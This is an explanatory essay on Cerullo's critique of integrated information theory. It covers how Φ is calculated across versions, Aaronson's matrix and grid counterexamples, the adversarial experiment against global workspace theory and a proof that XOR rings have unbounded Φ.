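# Cerullo's "The Problem with Phi": a critique of integrated information theory

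## Integrated information theory and the target of Cerullo's paper

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and that he and his colleagues have revised three times since. By consciousness they mean any kind of experience, including dreams. Its central claim is that consciousness is identical to integrated information, which is roughly the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. The amount of integrated information is written Φ (the Greek letter phi). In principle, one could learn how conscious a brain, an insect or a machine is by calculating its Φ. Tononi hopes to apply such measurements one day to patients who appear comatose.

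Cerullo (2015) argued in *The Problem with Phi* that Φ does not measure consciousness. To judge his objections, readers need a fairly precise idea of what Φ is and where it comes from.

### From experience to physical conditions

Neuroscientists usually study consciousness by looking for brain activity that accompanies reports of experience. Tononi instead starts from experience. He lists axioms, the properties he takes every conceivable experience to have, and then asks what a physical system must be like to support an experience with those properties. His answers are the theory's postulates.

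Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They illustrate its axioms with a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

| Axiom | In the bedroom | What the physical system must have |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience at all | Units that have effects and undergo them |
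| Intrinsicality | The scene exists for the person who wakes | Causal power over itself |
| Information | It is this scene, with a white wall | A specific state that it picks out as its cause, and another as its effect |
| Integration | The left side does not come as an experience apart from the right | Causal power that belongs to the whole and not to separate parts |
| Exclusion | It takes in the view ahead and leaves out the wall behind | A definite set of units, neither more nor fewer |
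| Composition | The body lies on the bed, the bed stands in the room | Subsets of units with causal powers of their own, which overlap |

Exclusion amounts to the claim that an experience has definite borders, so that overlapping systems cannot each be conscious. Unlike the theory's other axioms, it is not obvious from introspection, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) concede in *Integrated information theory*, a review somewhat sympathetic to the theory. They still think it a reasonable assumption.

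In the last step, Tononi identifies an experience with the right causal organisation, seen from within, rather than treating it as something that organisation produces. None of this follows logically from the axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* points out that some philosophers accept that experience exists but deny that it has any effects, which blocks the first move from axiom to postulate. Tononi defends the postulates as the best explanation of the axioms, so a reader can accept every axiom in the table and still doubt Φ.

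### Calculating Φ

The formula for Φ differs from version to version, and the current one takes many pages to state. In a May 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson extracted a much simpler formula from the technical papers.

Take a system of units that all update together, in steps, by a fixed rule. Divide the units into two groups, A and B. Hold the units in B at their current values, set those in A at random, and let the system take one step. If B's next state comes out the same whatever A was, then B does not depend on A. If it varies, the amount of variation (its entropy, in bits) measures the dependence: one bit if B is equally likely to land in either of two states, two bits for four states, and so on. Aaronson writes this quantity EI(A→B), for "effective information". Now do the same in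 the other direction and add:

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

That score is for one split, whereas Φ is meant to reflect the system's weakest point, the split across which the least information flows. A split that separates a single unit from the rest will always have a low score, because one unit has so little to influence or be influenced. Tononi therefore divides each split's score by the number of units in the smaller group and picks the split with the lowest result. Φ is that split's score before the division.

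The smallest case is a pair of on-off units, which has only one possible split. If each unit copies the other, randomising A makes B's next state equally likely to be on or off, which gives one bit. The reverse direction gives another bit. Dividing by the size of the smaller group, which is one unit, changes nothing, so Φ is 2 bits. If each unit instead copies itself, randomising A has no effect on B, which keeps repeating its own value. Both directions then give zero, and so Φ is zero. Neither pair loses any information, and they differ only in whether information crosses from one unit to the other.

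If two of the mutually copying pairs sit side by side with no link between them, the split that separates the pairs has a total of zero. The group of four therefore has a Φ of zero, although each pair on its own still has a Φ of 2 bits. Aaronson gave the theory credit for handling two separate brains in this way.

Several splits can tie for the lowest ratio even when their totals before division differ greatly, and Aaronson could not find any instruction from Tononi about which total to report. In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues resolve such ties for their own measure by choosing the split with the largest value before division.

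### What versions 3.0 and 4.0 changed

Version 3.0, set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), was current when Cerullo wrote. It stated the axioms and postulates explicitly and replaced the two-way sum with a stricter test, which cuts the connections between two groups in one direction at a time and keeps whichever cut makes the least difference. If B copies A while something outside the pair sets A, Aaronson's sum for the pair is 1 bit. Under version 3.0 its Φ is zero, because B has no connection to A and "cutting" in that direction changes nothing. The 2014 paper compares B to an employee who transcribes a board's meetings but cannot give the board feedback, and so is not an integral part of the board.

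Both versions also apply exclusion as a selection rule. Each candidate set of units gets a score for how integrated it is, and a set is a complex if it scores higher than every set that overlaps it. According to IIT, only a complex is conscious. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and one member of the pair alone scores 0.06. The pair is the complex, so under IIT the trio is not conscious, even though it is integrated.

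Those three scores are values of system integrated information, or φs, which version 4.0 distinguishes from Φ. φs measures how strongly a system resists division into independent parts, and it determines which systems are complexes. Φ, calculated afterwards, measures how much consciousness a complex has. It is the sum of the integrated information of the complex's "distinctions" and "relations". Distinctions are subsets of units that have an irreducible cause and effect of their own within the complex, and relations are the ways in which distinctions overlap. φs and Φ can differ widely. Six units that copy one another around a ring have a φs of 1.74 and a Φ of only 7.65. Six units in a lattice with more varied connections reach a Φ of 6,747, because that system has 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations among them.

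A value of Φ therefore means little unless one knows which version it belongs to. The values above also all come from toy networks. Nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that the current mathematics does not even define Φ for such a system.

### Same behaviour, different verdict

In a feed-forward system, signals run from input to output and never loop back. Under versions 3.0 and 4.0, every such system scores zero for the same reason as the one-way pair, however large and complicated it is. The later layers do not affect the input layer, so a cut in that direction changes nothing.

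Feed-forward systems can do what looped systems do. Oizumi and colleagues took a small looped network with a Φ of 0.76 and built a feed-forward network, with many more units, that gave the same outputs for the same inputs over at least four time steps. According to their theory, the looped network is conscious and the feed-forward one is what philosophers call a zombie, something that behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing.

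A system's Φ depends on how its units are connected, not only on whether they form loops. Albantakis and colleagues describe three devices that count eight coins and then open a gate. Each has three units and passes through an equivalent cycle of eight internal states, but the units are connected differently. One device has a Φ of 21.01. Another has the same φs but a Φ of 3.64. In the third, one unit feeds the other two and gets nothing back, so the device as a whole has a φs of zero and splits into two smaller complexes. According to the theory, then, consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring rather than its behaviour. For the same reason, the theory's proponents deny that a conventional digital computer could have experience like ours, whatever program it ran.

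### Which problem IIT addresses

The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all. Aaronson thinks no scientific theory can answer it, because one can always imagine a world with the same physical facts in which nobody feels anything. He even imagined beings with a trillion times the Φ of a human and no inner life. He proposed the more modest "pretty-hard problem" of determining which physical systems are conscious, in agreement with common sense wherever common sense is clear. A solution should classify people as conscious, dogs and horses as somewhat less conscious, and rocks and livers as not conscious.

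Chalmers, commenting under the post, objected that this description covers two different tasks. A theory could try to match our intuitions about which systems are conscious, or it could try to be correct about which ones are, and he took IIT to aim at correctness. An absurd-looking Φ refutes a theory outright if the test is agreement with intuition, but if the test is correctness, a defender can reply that the intuition is wrong.

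Cerullo holds that IIT addresses only the pretty-hard problem. Even if the theory were true, he argues, it would not explain why integrated information is consciousness, though he grants that its main rivals have the same limitation. Tononi suggests that one can avoid the hard problem by going from experience to the brain instead of from the brain to experience, but Cerullo thinks this misunderstands the problem. Barrett and colleagues view the strategy more favourably and credit IIT with taking on the hard problem "backwards". Still, Cerullo seems right that IIT does not solve it. The axioms describe what experience is like, and the postulates propose what physical organisation would match that description. This leaves open why that organisation should feel like anything, unless one accepts the identity of consciousness and integrated information as a basic fact that needs no further reason.

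### The paper and its claim

Michael Cerullo, of the Cincinnati Institute for Cognitive Science, published his paper on 17 September 2015 in *PLOS Computational Biology*, where version 3.0 of IIT had appeared the year before and version 4.0 would appear in 2023. In the title of a 2011 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he had called IIT a promising but ultimately incomplete theory. By 2015 he was harsher, writing that the theory deserved praise for attempting a precise measure but "ultimately fails in its stated goal".

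Cerullo begins with the principle from which he thinks Φ derives, that an experience is conscious to the degree that it rules out alternatives. He finds no argument for it beyond Tononi's intuition about a person and a photodiode facing a dark room. He then disputes the evidence by inventing a deliberately trivial theory that makes the same predictions, and presents a thought experiment about replacing neurons with machines. Finally, he considers simple systems with enormous Φ, such as a grid of identical logic gates, and concludes that Φ could at best measure some primitive form of experience that has little to do with human waking consciousness.

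Cerullo does not calculate any values of Φ himself. The figures he cites come from the 2014 exchange between Aaronson and Tononi. He quotes the theory mostly from Tononi's 2008 statement of version 2.0 because, he argues, the abstract definition of integrated information has stayed the same while the mathematics changed. He objects to the identity between consciousness and integrated information, so a new formula does not by itself answer him. The claims he borrows about particular systems are more vulnerable to a new formula because they depend on how Φ is calculated.

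Cerullo frames his conclusion in terms of sufficient and necessary conditions. Φ is sufficient for consciousness if every system with high Φ is conscious, and necessary if no system without it is conscious. An identity between Φ and consciousness requires both, and Albantakis and colleagues claim both for the physical properties in their postulates. They argue that these properties are sufficient because no other property is essential to experience, so consciousness requires no other physical property. Their argument works only if every physical requirement for consciousness corresponds to something essential in experience, which is a large assumption.

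Cerullo argues that nobody has shown Φ to be sufficient for consciousness, and that even if one grants the theory's founding principle, Φ is at most necessary. In his introduction he promises to argue that integrated information is *not* sufficient, but a missing justification cannot establish that. Aaronson does claim that Φ is not sufficient and supports the claim with a construction, though he leaves open that a large Φ may be one necessary condition among many. If Φ were necessary but not sufficient, a value of zero would rule out consciousness in an unresponsive patient, while a high value would not settle whether the patient was conscious.

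## Whether argument and evidence support Φ as a measure of consciousness

### The photodiode and the person

Tononi's case for integrated information begins with a photodiode, a simple light sensor with two states. The photodiode faces a dark room, and so does a person who is awake. Both register that the room is dark, yet hardly anyone believes that the photodiode has an experience like the person's. In his 2008 paper Tononi explained the difference with an argument that runs roughly like this:

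1. The photodiode and the person both distinguish dark from light.
2. In doing so, the photodiode rules out one alternative, a light room. The person rules out every other scene they could perceive.
3. Information is the reduction of uncertainty, so the person generates far more of it.
4. The person is clearly conscious, and the photodiode is not, or barely.
5. Therefore a system is conscious to the degree that it rules out alternatives, provided that it does so as a single system.

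Cerullo's example of the second premise is that the person can tell that no blue elephants are running around the room. They can rule out elephants without thinking about them, because an elephant would have put their brain into a different state. Cerullo uses the name "principle of information exclusion" for the idea that consciousness grows as more alternatives are ruled out. This principle differs from IIT's exclusion axiom, which concerns the borders of an experience.

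The conclusion could be false even if all four premises were true. Cerullo says he does not share Tononi's intuition, and he offers another explanation for why conscious brains discriminate among so many states, which is that the function of a brain is to represent information. Conscious brains would then have a large repertoire of states even if that repertoire contributed nothing to consciousness. The comparison between a person and a photodiode is also very loose. A person, unlike a photodiode, has memory, attention, a body and billions of cells connected in loops, and the example does not show which of these differences matters.

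Tononi narrowed the candidates a little with a second thought experiment, which Cerullo leaves out. A camera chip with a million photodiodes can distinguish an enormous number of scenes, but each photodiode works independently, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change what it registers. This example explains why Tononi added the proviso about a single system, but not why ruling out alternatives should matter at all.

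### From intuition to axiom

In version 3.0 the principle became part of the information axiom, which has two parts. Cerullo accepts the first, that each experience differs from other possible experiences. According to the second, an experience of darkness "is what it is by differing" from an immense number of others. Cerullo objects that Tononi added this himself and that people don't find it when they examine their experience.

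The axiom's current wording is more cautious. Barrett and colleagues quote it as "Experience is specific: it is this one", which is hard to deny. But the calculation in version 4.0 still uses alternatives, because it compares a system's present state with all the states it could have been in and treats each as equally likely beforehand. Cerullo's objection therefore still applies, but to the step from the axiom to the measure.

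Cerullo also complained that version 3.0 confuses the unity of experience with the integration of a mechanism. I can notice that I experience sights and sounds together without learning anything about how my neurons are connected. Version 4.0 treats the unity of experience as an axiom and the integration of the mechanism as a postulate. This separation makes the inference from the axiom to the postulate easier to see but doesn't strengthen it.

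Cerullo takes his objection to the exclusion axiom from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had argued that Tononi's theory implies that the United States is conscious. On Cerullo's account, Schwitzgebel regards the axiom as an ad hoc way to avoid such results and thinks it has strange results of its own. Suppose a tiny organism became part of someone's brain, and the brain and organism together were more integrated than the brain alone. Only the larger system would then count as conscious, and the person would immediately lose consciousness.

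The example works only if the organism raises the score, and adding a unit can also lower it. A defender might also say that the larger system would have almost the same experience as the person had before, so nobody would black out. Even so, a tiny difference in integration would decide which object is conscious, and Cerullo asks how anyone could find out that they were part of a larger conscious entity. Mørch argued in 2019 that exclusion conflicts with another axiom, because consciousness is supposed to be intrinsic, yet under exclusion it depends on what surrounds the system. Barrett and colleagues discuss this argument and answer that "intrinsic" only means independent of an outside observer's point of view.

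### A rival theory built on feedback

If a person differs from a photodiode in many ways, one could base a theory of consciousness on any of them. Cerullo constructed one such theory, the Circular Coordinated Message Theory (CCMT), to test IIT's empirical support. It is based on feedback. When a person looks into the dark room, information loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, whereas nothing circulates in the photodiode. In CCMT, the amount of consciousness is Omicron, the information circulating in the whole system minus that circulating in a minimal partition of it.

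Tononi cites two facts about the brain in support of IIT. One concerns split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres. Many studies suggest that these patients have two streams of consciousness. According to IIT, the cut turns one complex into two, each with nearly as much Φ as the original, because the hemispheres duplicate so much of each other. CCMT gives the same result, since each hemisphere keeps many of its own loops.

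The other fact is that removing the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, hardly affects consciousness. Tononi says this is because its modules lack sideways connections and so integrate little information. According to CCMT, it is because the same missing connections prevent information from circulating. (Aaronson separately objected that Tononi judges the cerebellum and simple grids of logic gates by different standards.) Cerullo suspects it is because the cerebellum supports movement rather than the functions he thinks are central to consciousness, such as attention.

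Cerullo's parody is weaker than he suggests. He never gives a formula for Omicron, so nobody can check his statement that each hemisphere's Omicron stays high. The choice of feedback is not arbitrary either, since IIT also requires it. Cerullo notes that feed-forward systems have a Φ of zero. Both theories also compare a whole with a partition of it. CCMT is roughly IIT without the large repertoire of alternatives, so it is unsurprising that the two agree in cases where the presence of loops decides whether a system counts as conscious.

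But the missing component is the principle of information exclusion. If the conclusions about split brains and the cerebellum are the same without that principle, they are not evidence for it.

Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, replied that Cerullo was judging a scientific theory as if it were philosophy. They argued that evidence is always compatible with more than one theory, and that anyone can invent a trivial theory that matches a successful one. In their view, CCMT would need to make quantitative predictions in many different cases to be a serious rival, and even then its equal success would not count against IIT's explanatory power.

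I think this shows that Cerullo went too far in concluding that IIT has no explanatory power at all. However, IIT also fails the standard that Lombardi and López set for CCMT, at least for brains, because nobody has calculated a brain's Φ. Tononi reached his conclusions by reasoning informally from anatomy, just as Cerullo did for Omicron. A tie with a trivial theory does little harm to a theory with many precise predictions to its credit, but the tie here covers two facts that neurologists knew before IIT existed.

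### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

Tononi also cited research on brain activity in sleep and wakefulness, which Cerullo dismissed as merely consistent with IIT. The strongest work of this kind uses the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response with electrodes on the scalp. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) describes the calculation. A statistical test turns the response into a grid of ones and zeros showing where and when activity was significant. A compression algorithm then measures the grid's complexity, with an adjustment for its mix of ones and zeros. Responses that stay in one place or repeat the same pattern everywhere score low because they compress well, while those that spread widely and differ from place to place score high.

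PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in people who are awake and resting. It also detects most brain-injured patients who are minimally conscious, meaning that they show slight but definite signs of awareness. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) reports scores above an established cutoff in 11 of 12 such patients, and *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* (2024) reports that PCI detected 94% of the 38 in a larger group. The 2020 study also found high scores in 4 of 11 patients who showed no signs of awareness. Those four may have had a capacity for consciousness that they could not express, but we cannot check this from their behaviour.

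Barrett and colleagues call PCI a proxy for Φ and object when researchers describe such measures as approximations. For example, Newton's theory approximates the path that Einstein's theory predicts for a rocket, because both theories give definite answers and physicists can put a limit on the difference. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects the two.

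PCI cannot approximate Φ while Φ remains undefined for brains. Φ is undefined there because its formula requires the probability of a system's next state given its present state alone, while in the usual models of brain activity the next state also depends on earlier ones. Barrett and colleagues add that the available proxies for Φ reflect at most two of IIT's six axioms, and that changing a single setting in a model often raises one proxy and lowers another.

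They give IIT credit for the index, which they doubt anyone would have developed without some version of the theory. But the results fit equally well with a weaker theory that treats integration and variety as correlates of consciousness without identifying consciousness with Φ. The results arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a leading role.

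### The test against global workspace theory

Proponents of the two theories agreed to test them against each other in a joint experiment with researchers who favoured neither. Both camps settled the predictions and the criteria for failure in advance, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team recorded brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 participants, with magnetic sensors in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy.

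| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the image? | At the back of the cortex; prefrontal data should add nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | Category (such as face or object) in both; orientation clearly at the back, with little or no sign of it in prefrontal cortex; prefrontal data added nothing |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
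| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one partly favoured workspace theory |

The most direct challenge to IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex. This null result is not decisive, because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in early visual areas. Another difficulty was that information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although people went on seeing the face. Workspace theory did no better, because it had no explanation for how the brain registered that the image had gone.

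None of this tested Φ directly. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test, so they tested each theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness is located. IIT's proponents infer from theory and anatomy that the complex with the highest Φ is probably at the back of the cortex, and they could revise that location without changing the formula.

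The experiment does bear on Cerullo's parody, because feedback theories of vision have real defenders. These theories hold that people become conscious of an image when signals from higher visual areas return to earlier ones. Ferrante and colleagues note that such a theory may share IIT's prediction about duration, which passed its test. IIT's more distinctive prediction, about synchrony, failed. So IIT's best result was again one that a simpler theory about loops might have predicted.

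More evidence should come from animal experiments. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

### The dispute over testability

In September 2023, a group of researchers posted an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues expanded on the letter in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), arguing that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Calculating Φ for a person would mean considering every component of the brain at every scale of space and time, which they regard as impossible. They also object that IIT attributes consciousness to inactive logic gates, where it has no observable consequences, and compare this to saying that the gates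 have souls. They expect almost any sensible measure of complexity, not just PCI, to distinguish waking from unconscious states.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, replied that IIT accounts for consciousness in "objective, testable terms". They blamed the attack on a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. They wrote that the letter "had much fervor and little fact", a line The New York Times (2025) quoted. Erik Hoel, one of the reply's co-authors, had told Scientific American in 2023 that nobody in the field has perfect brain scans, so IIT is not the only theory that lacks meaningful tests.

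Hoel is right that practical limits do not make a theory unscientific, and Klincewicz and colleagues accept this. But even perfect scans would not yield a value of Φ for a brain, because the current formula does not define one. A later version of the mathematics might fix this, though Barrett and colleagues take no position on whether anyone can. To me, this makes IIT look unfinished, which is a milder criticism than calling it pseudoscience but still a serious one for a theory that offers Φ as a measure.

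IIT's defenders also say their work is unfinished. According to Hendren (2026), in *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, the first step is to show that experience is identical to causal structure in the cases people can partly analyse by introspection, namely experiences of space, time and objects. For space, the proposal is that connected patches of a grid of neurons overlap in the same way as regions of the visual field. CCMT has nothing comparable. But Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can work out these overlaps in simple models without computing Φ, so success here would support IIT's account of what experience is like without showing that Φ measures how much of it there is.

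## Simple systems with large Φ

Even if Tononi's arguments for Φ are weak, Φ might still happen to measure consciousness. A counterexample would rule that out. Cerullo took his counterexample from Aaronson, who in May 2014 set out to describe a system with an enormous Φ that nobody would call conscious.

### Aaronson's matrix

The smallest version of Aaronson's system has four units, each holding a whole number from 0 to 100. Sums wrap around at 101, as hours do at 12 on a clock. If the units currently hold a, b, c and d, then at the next step:

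- units 1 and 2 both take the value a + b + c + d
- units 3 and 4 both take the value a + 2b + 4c + 8d

The multipliers come from a Vandermonde matrix, a grid of numbers with the powers of 1 in its first row, the powers of 2 in its second, and so on. Aaronson chose it because every block of the matrix passes on as much information as a block of its size can, if the numbers wrap around at a large enough prime, p. So however one divides the units into two groups, each group's next state depends as heavily as possible on the other group.

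With the full matrix, every split has the same score after division by the size of the smaller group, so all the splits tie for weakest and the formula doesn't give a single value of Φ. With four units and p = 101, Φ could be 13.3 bits (from splitting off one unit) or 26.6 bits (from splitting the units two and two). Aaronson therefore used only the first half of the rows and repeated each one, which is why the units above come in identical pairs. This makes the split that keeps each pair together weaker than all the others.

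To calculate Φ, put units 1 and 2 in group A and units 3 and 4 in group B. Hold B fixed and set A at random. Unit 3's next value is then a + 2b plus a constant, which is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so it carries log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits. Unit 4 always matches unit 3 and adds nothing. The reverse direction also gives 6.66 bits, for a total of 13.3, or 6.66 after division by two. Every other split scores 13.3 after division. For example, if units 1 and 3 face units 2 and 4, all 26.6 bits cross. The weakest split is therefore the one between the pairs, and Φ is 13.3 bits, half of the 26.6 bits that the four units can hold. For n units (where n is a multiple of four), the general result is:

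Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

Aaronson noted the irony that he had obtained a definite, large Φ by *reducing* the integration in his system, and he took this as a sign that the definition was fragile. Version 4.0 breaks ties by picking the largest of the tied values, so under that rule he could have kept the original matrix and reported 26.6 bits.

Aaronson estimated that with about 10¹⁴ units, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. Yet the full matrix only converts a polynomial's coefficients into its values at a series of points. Reed–Solomon codes use the same operation to protect data on CDs and DVDs. The disc stores more values than the polynomial has coefficients, so a player can recover the data after a scratch destroys some of the values. This works because every stored value depends on all the data. The same dependence makes Φ large, but nobody thinks it makes a DVD player conscious.

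### Sparse wiring and the square grid

A matrix is an abstraction, and Tononi holds that only physical components have a Φ. Aaronson's later post *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines* reports that Tononi made this point about the Vandermonde matrix. In a real circuit, each logic gate connects to a few others rather than to billions, which might lower Φ.

Aaronson replied that sparse wiring can integrate information too. Engineers use low-density parity-check codes, in which each check involves only a few bits, but the checks overlap so much that every large set of outputs depends on every large set of inputs. The underlying structure is an expander graph, a sparse network in which every small group of nodes connects to a larger group. Three wires per node are enough. If each node is an XOR gate, which turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on, then randomising any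 one input randomises the output, so no dependence is lost. Aaronson did not work out a full example and prove that its Φ was large, though he was confident that someone could. Some objected that his systems lacked feedback, and he answered that one could feed each output back in as the next input.

Expander graphs are hard to build because so many long wires have to fit into the available space. Aaronson noted that brains have the same difficulty, with a mass of connecting fibres filling their interior. But Tononi soon offered a counterexample with no long wires, a flat square grid of XOR gates. In a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published with a rebuttal in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious and said the grid would be too.

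In such a grid, each gate connects only to its neighbours. If n gates form a square with √n gates on each side, a cut down the middle crosses about √n connections, and Φ is about √n. A grid of 10,000 gates has a Φ of about 100. If the same gates form a line, a cut through the middle crosses only one connection, so Φ stays roughly constant however long the line is. Aaronson objected that this difference was a strange basis for deciding which systems are conscious.

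Cerullo misreported the result, writing that an *n* by *n* grid has a Φ of √n. Such a grid has n² gates and a Φ of about n, so for a 100 by 100 grid his formula gives 10 instead of about 100. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on Φ growing without limit as the grid gets larger.

### The result in version 4.0

Tononi noted that Aaronson's calculations did not use version 3.0, though his reply did not depend on this. A defender of the current theory could still hope that a newer formula would give simple networks a small Φ. A large network might also not be a complex, in which case its large Φ would not belong to any conscious entity.

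The six-unit lattice with a Φ of 6,747 in version 4.0 had already cast doubt on the first hope. In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) showed that the sums that make up Φ can grow hyper-exponentially with the number of units, and they expect "hyper-astronomical" values in dense lattices such as those at the back of the cortex. But they were studying how large Φ could be, and did not show that their high-scoring constructions were complexes.

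In October 2026, Mayeux proved in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* that a very simple system, a ring of on-off units, is a complex and has a Φ that grows without bound. At each step, a unit's new state depends on its own state and those of its next two neighbours clockwise. It turns on if an odd number of the three are on. The proof covers rings of eight or more units, except those where the number of units is a multiple of three. Language models wrote much of the detailed proof from statements set by Mayeux, and the proof checker Lean verified every step against a formal version of the theory's definitions.

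The condition about multiples of three ensures that each state of the ring has exactly one possible predecessor. In a ring of nine, the repeating pattern on-on-off and the state with all units off both lead to all units being off, so the present state would give less information about its cause.

The first half of the proof concerns φs, the quantity that decides which systems are complexes. Cutting an input to an XOR unit makes its next state random, which loses one bit, so the φs of the whole ring is the number of units that the weakest split disturbs, which is at least four. If a unit is missing, however, the unit just before the gap has already lost an input, and the remaining units can be split in a way that disturbs only one of them. Mayeux showed that a part with k units therefore has a φs of at most 4k/(k + 1), which is always below 4. The whole ring thus has a higher φs than any of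 its parts, whatever state it is in.

Φ adds up a system's distinctions and relations. Mayeux proved that when all the units in the ring are on, every arc of three or more neighbouring units is a distinction. The number of arcs that pass through a given unit grows with the square of the ring's size, and any two or more of these arcs form a relation because they overlap at that unit. Each additional arc therefore doubles the number of combinations.

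For a ring of 20 units, the proof counts 81 arcs through one unit but uses only 50 to keep the formula simple. Those 50 arcs have about 10¹⁵ combinations, each contributing at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ to Φ, so Φ is above 2.6 × 10⁷. The same calculation for 40 units gives a Φ above 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. These estimates are deliberately low, and the formula gives no useful bound for rings of 11 units or fewer.

These numbers should not be compared with Aaronson's. In his 2014 formula, six on-off units can have a Φ of at most 6 bits, because they hold only 6 bits of information, whereas the six-unit lattice reaches 6,747 in version 4.0 by counting overlaps. Mayeux's ring shows the difference even more clearly. Two bits cross in each direction when a ring of any size is cut in half, so Aaronson's formula always gives it a Φ of 4 bits.

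Φ can also be ambiguous within a single version of the theory. In version 3.0, a set of units can have several equally good candidates for its cause or effect, and the choice among them changes the result. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, computed every permissible Φ value for ten small published systems and found a unique value for only one. A network of one AND gate and one OR gate had 83 values, some zero and some positive, so the theory did not determine whether it was conscious. Similar ties can arise in version 4.0. Mayeux's lower bound holds despite them because the arcs in the proof count as distinctions whichever candidates one chooses.

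### What the counterexample establishes

With Mayeux's theorem, the argument against IIT runs as follows:

1. If IIT is true, every complex is conscious, and its Φ is the amount of its consciousness.
2. For any finite Φ that a human brain might have, some ring of XOR units is a complex with a larger one.
3. No ring of XOR units is more conscious than a human being.
4. Therefore IIT is false, and a large Φ is not sufficient for a large amount of consciousness.

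The second premise is now a theorem, but it does not show that anyone could build such a ring. Aaronson's 10¹⁴ units were within reach of existing technology. In version 4.0, however, the maximum possible Φ grows much faster with size than a ring's Φ does. To match a 600-unit network with the maximum Φ, a ring would need more units than there are atoms in the observable universe. If brains come anywhere near the maximum, as Tononi's "hyper-astronomical" values might suggest, every ring that could exist would have far less Φ than a person. Nobody can settle this while Φ remains undefined for brains. But IIT is supposed to hold for every possible system, so a counterexample counts against it even if nobody could build it.

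The argument also bears only on whether Φ is sufficient for consciousness, since neither Aaronson nor Mayeux offers a conscious system without any Φ. Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate under Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch, agreed with Aaronson that Φ could be at most a necessary condition. He suggested that Tononi might have to give up the claim that Φ is sufficient to win over other scientists.

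### Can science overrule common sense?

Tononi rejects the third premise. He argues that people once found it obvious that the Sun went around the Earth, and that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts rather than by intuitions about grids.

Aaronson replied that some judgements fix what a word means. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, people would conclude that it was broken or measured something other than heat. Physicists later gave heat an unfamiliar definition, in terms of the motion of molecules, but boiling water is still hotter than ice under that definition. Aaronson thinks a theory of consciousness must likewise get the clear cases right, including error-correcting codes, which he considers not conscious, before anyone trusts it about fetuses or coma patients.

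Griffith had compared IIT to Kelvin's temperature scale, on which even very cold objects contain some heat. Aaronson answered that IIT was more like a theory on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun while a popsicle is colder. He was objecting to how IIT ranks systems, not to the idea that simple things might be slightly conscious.

Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, argues that if a theory fits the data from humans and is more elegant than its rivals, perhaps we should accept what it implies about grids, as we accept the strange implications of physics. This seems right, but the strength of the counterexample then depends on how good the human evidence is. That evidence supports a link between consciousness and loops and varied activity much better than it supports any formula for Φ, so it gives little reason to overrule a confident judgement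 that a grid of XOR gates is not conscious.

Tononi also cited IIT's success in explaining why the cerebellum is unconscious. Aaronson found this inconsistent, because calling the cerebellum unconscious relies on the same common sense that Tononi had refused to apply to the grid. For all anyone knows, the cerebellum has a separate consciousness that the patient never notices.

A defender of IIT can partly answer this by pointing out that patients who lose the cerebellum still report ordinary experiences, which shows that the cerebellum is not part of the system that has *those* experiences. The defender can credit IIT with predicting this without assuming that the cerebellum feels nothing. But a correct prediction about which parts of a brain contribute to its owner's experience provides no evidence about whether a grid on a workbench has experiences of its own.

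### The experience of empty space

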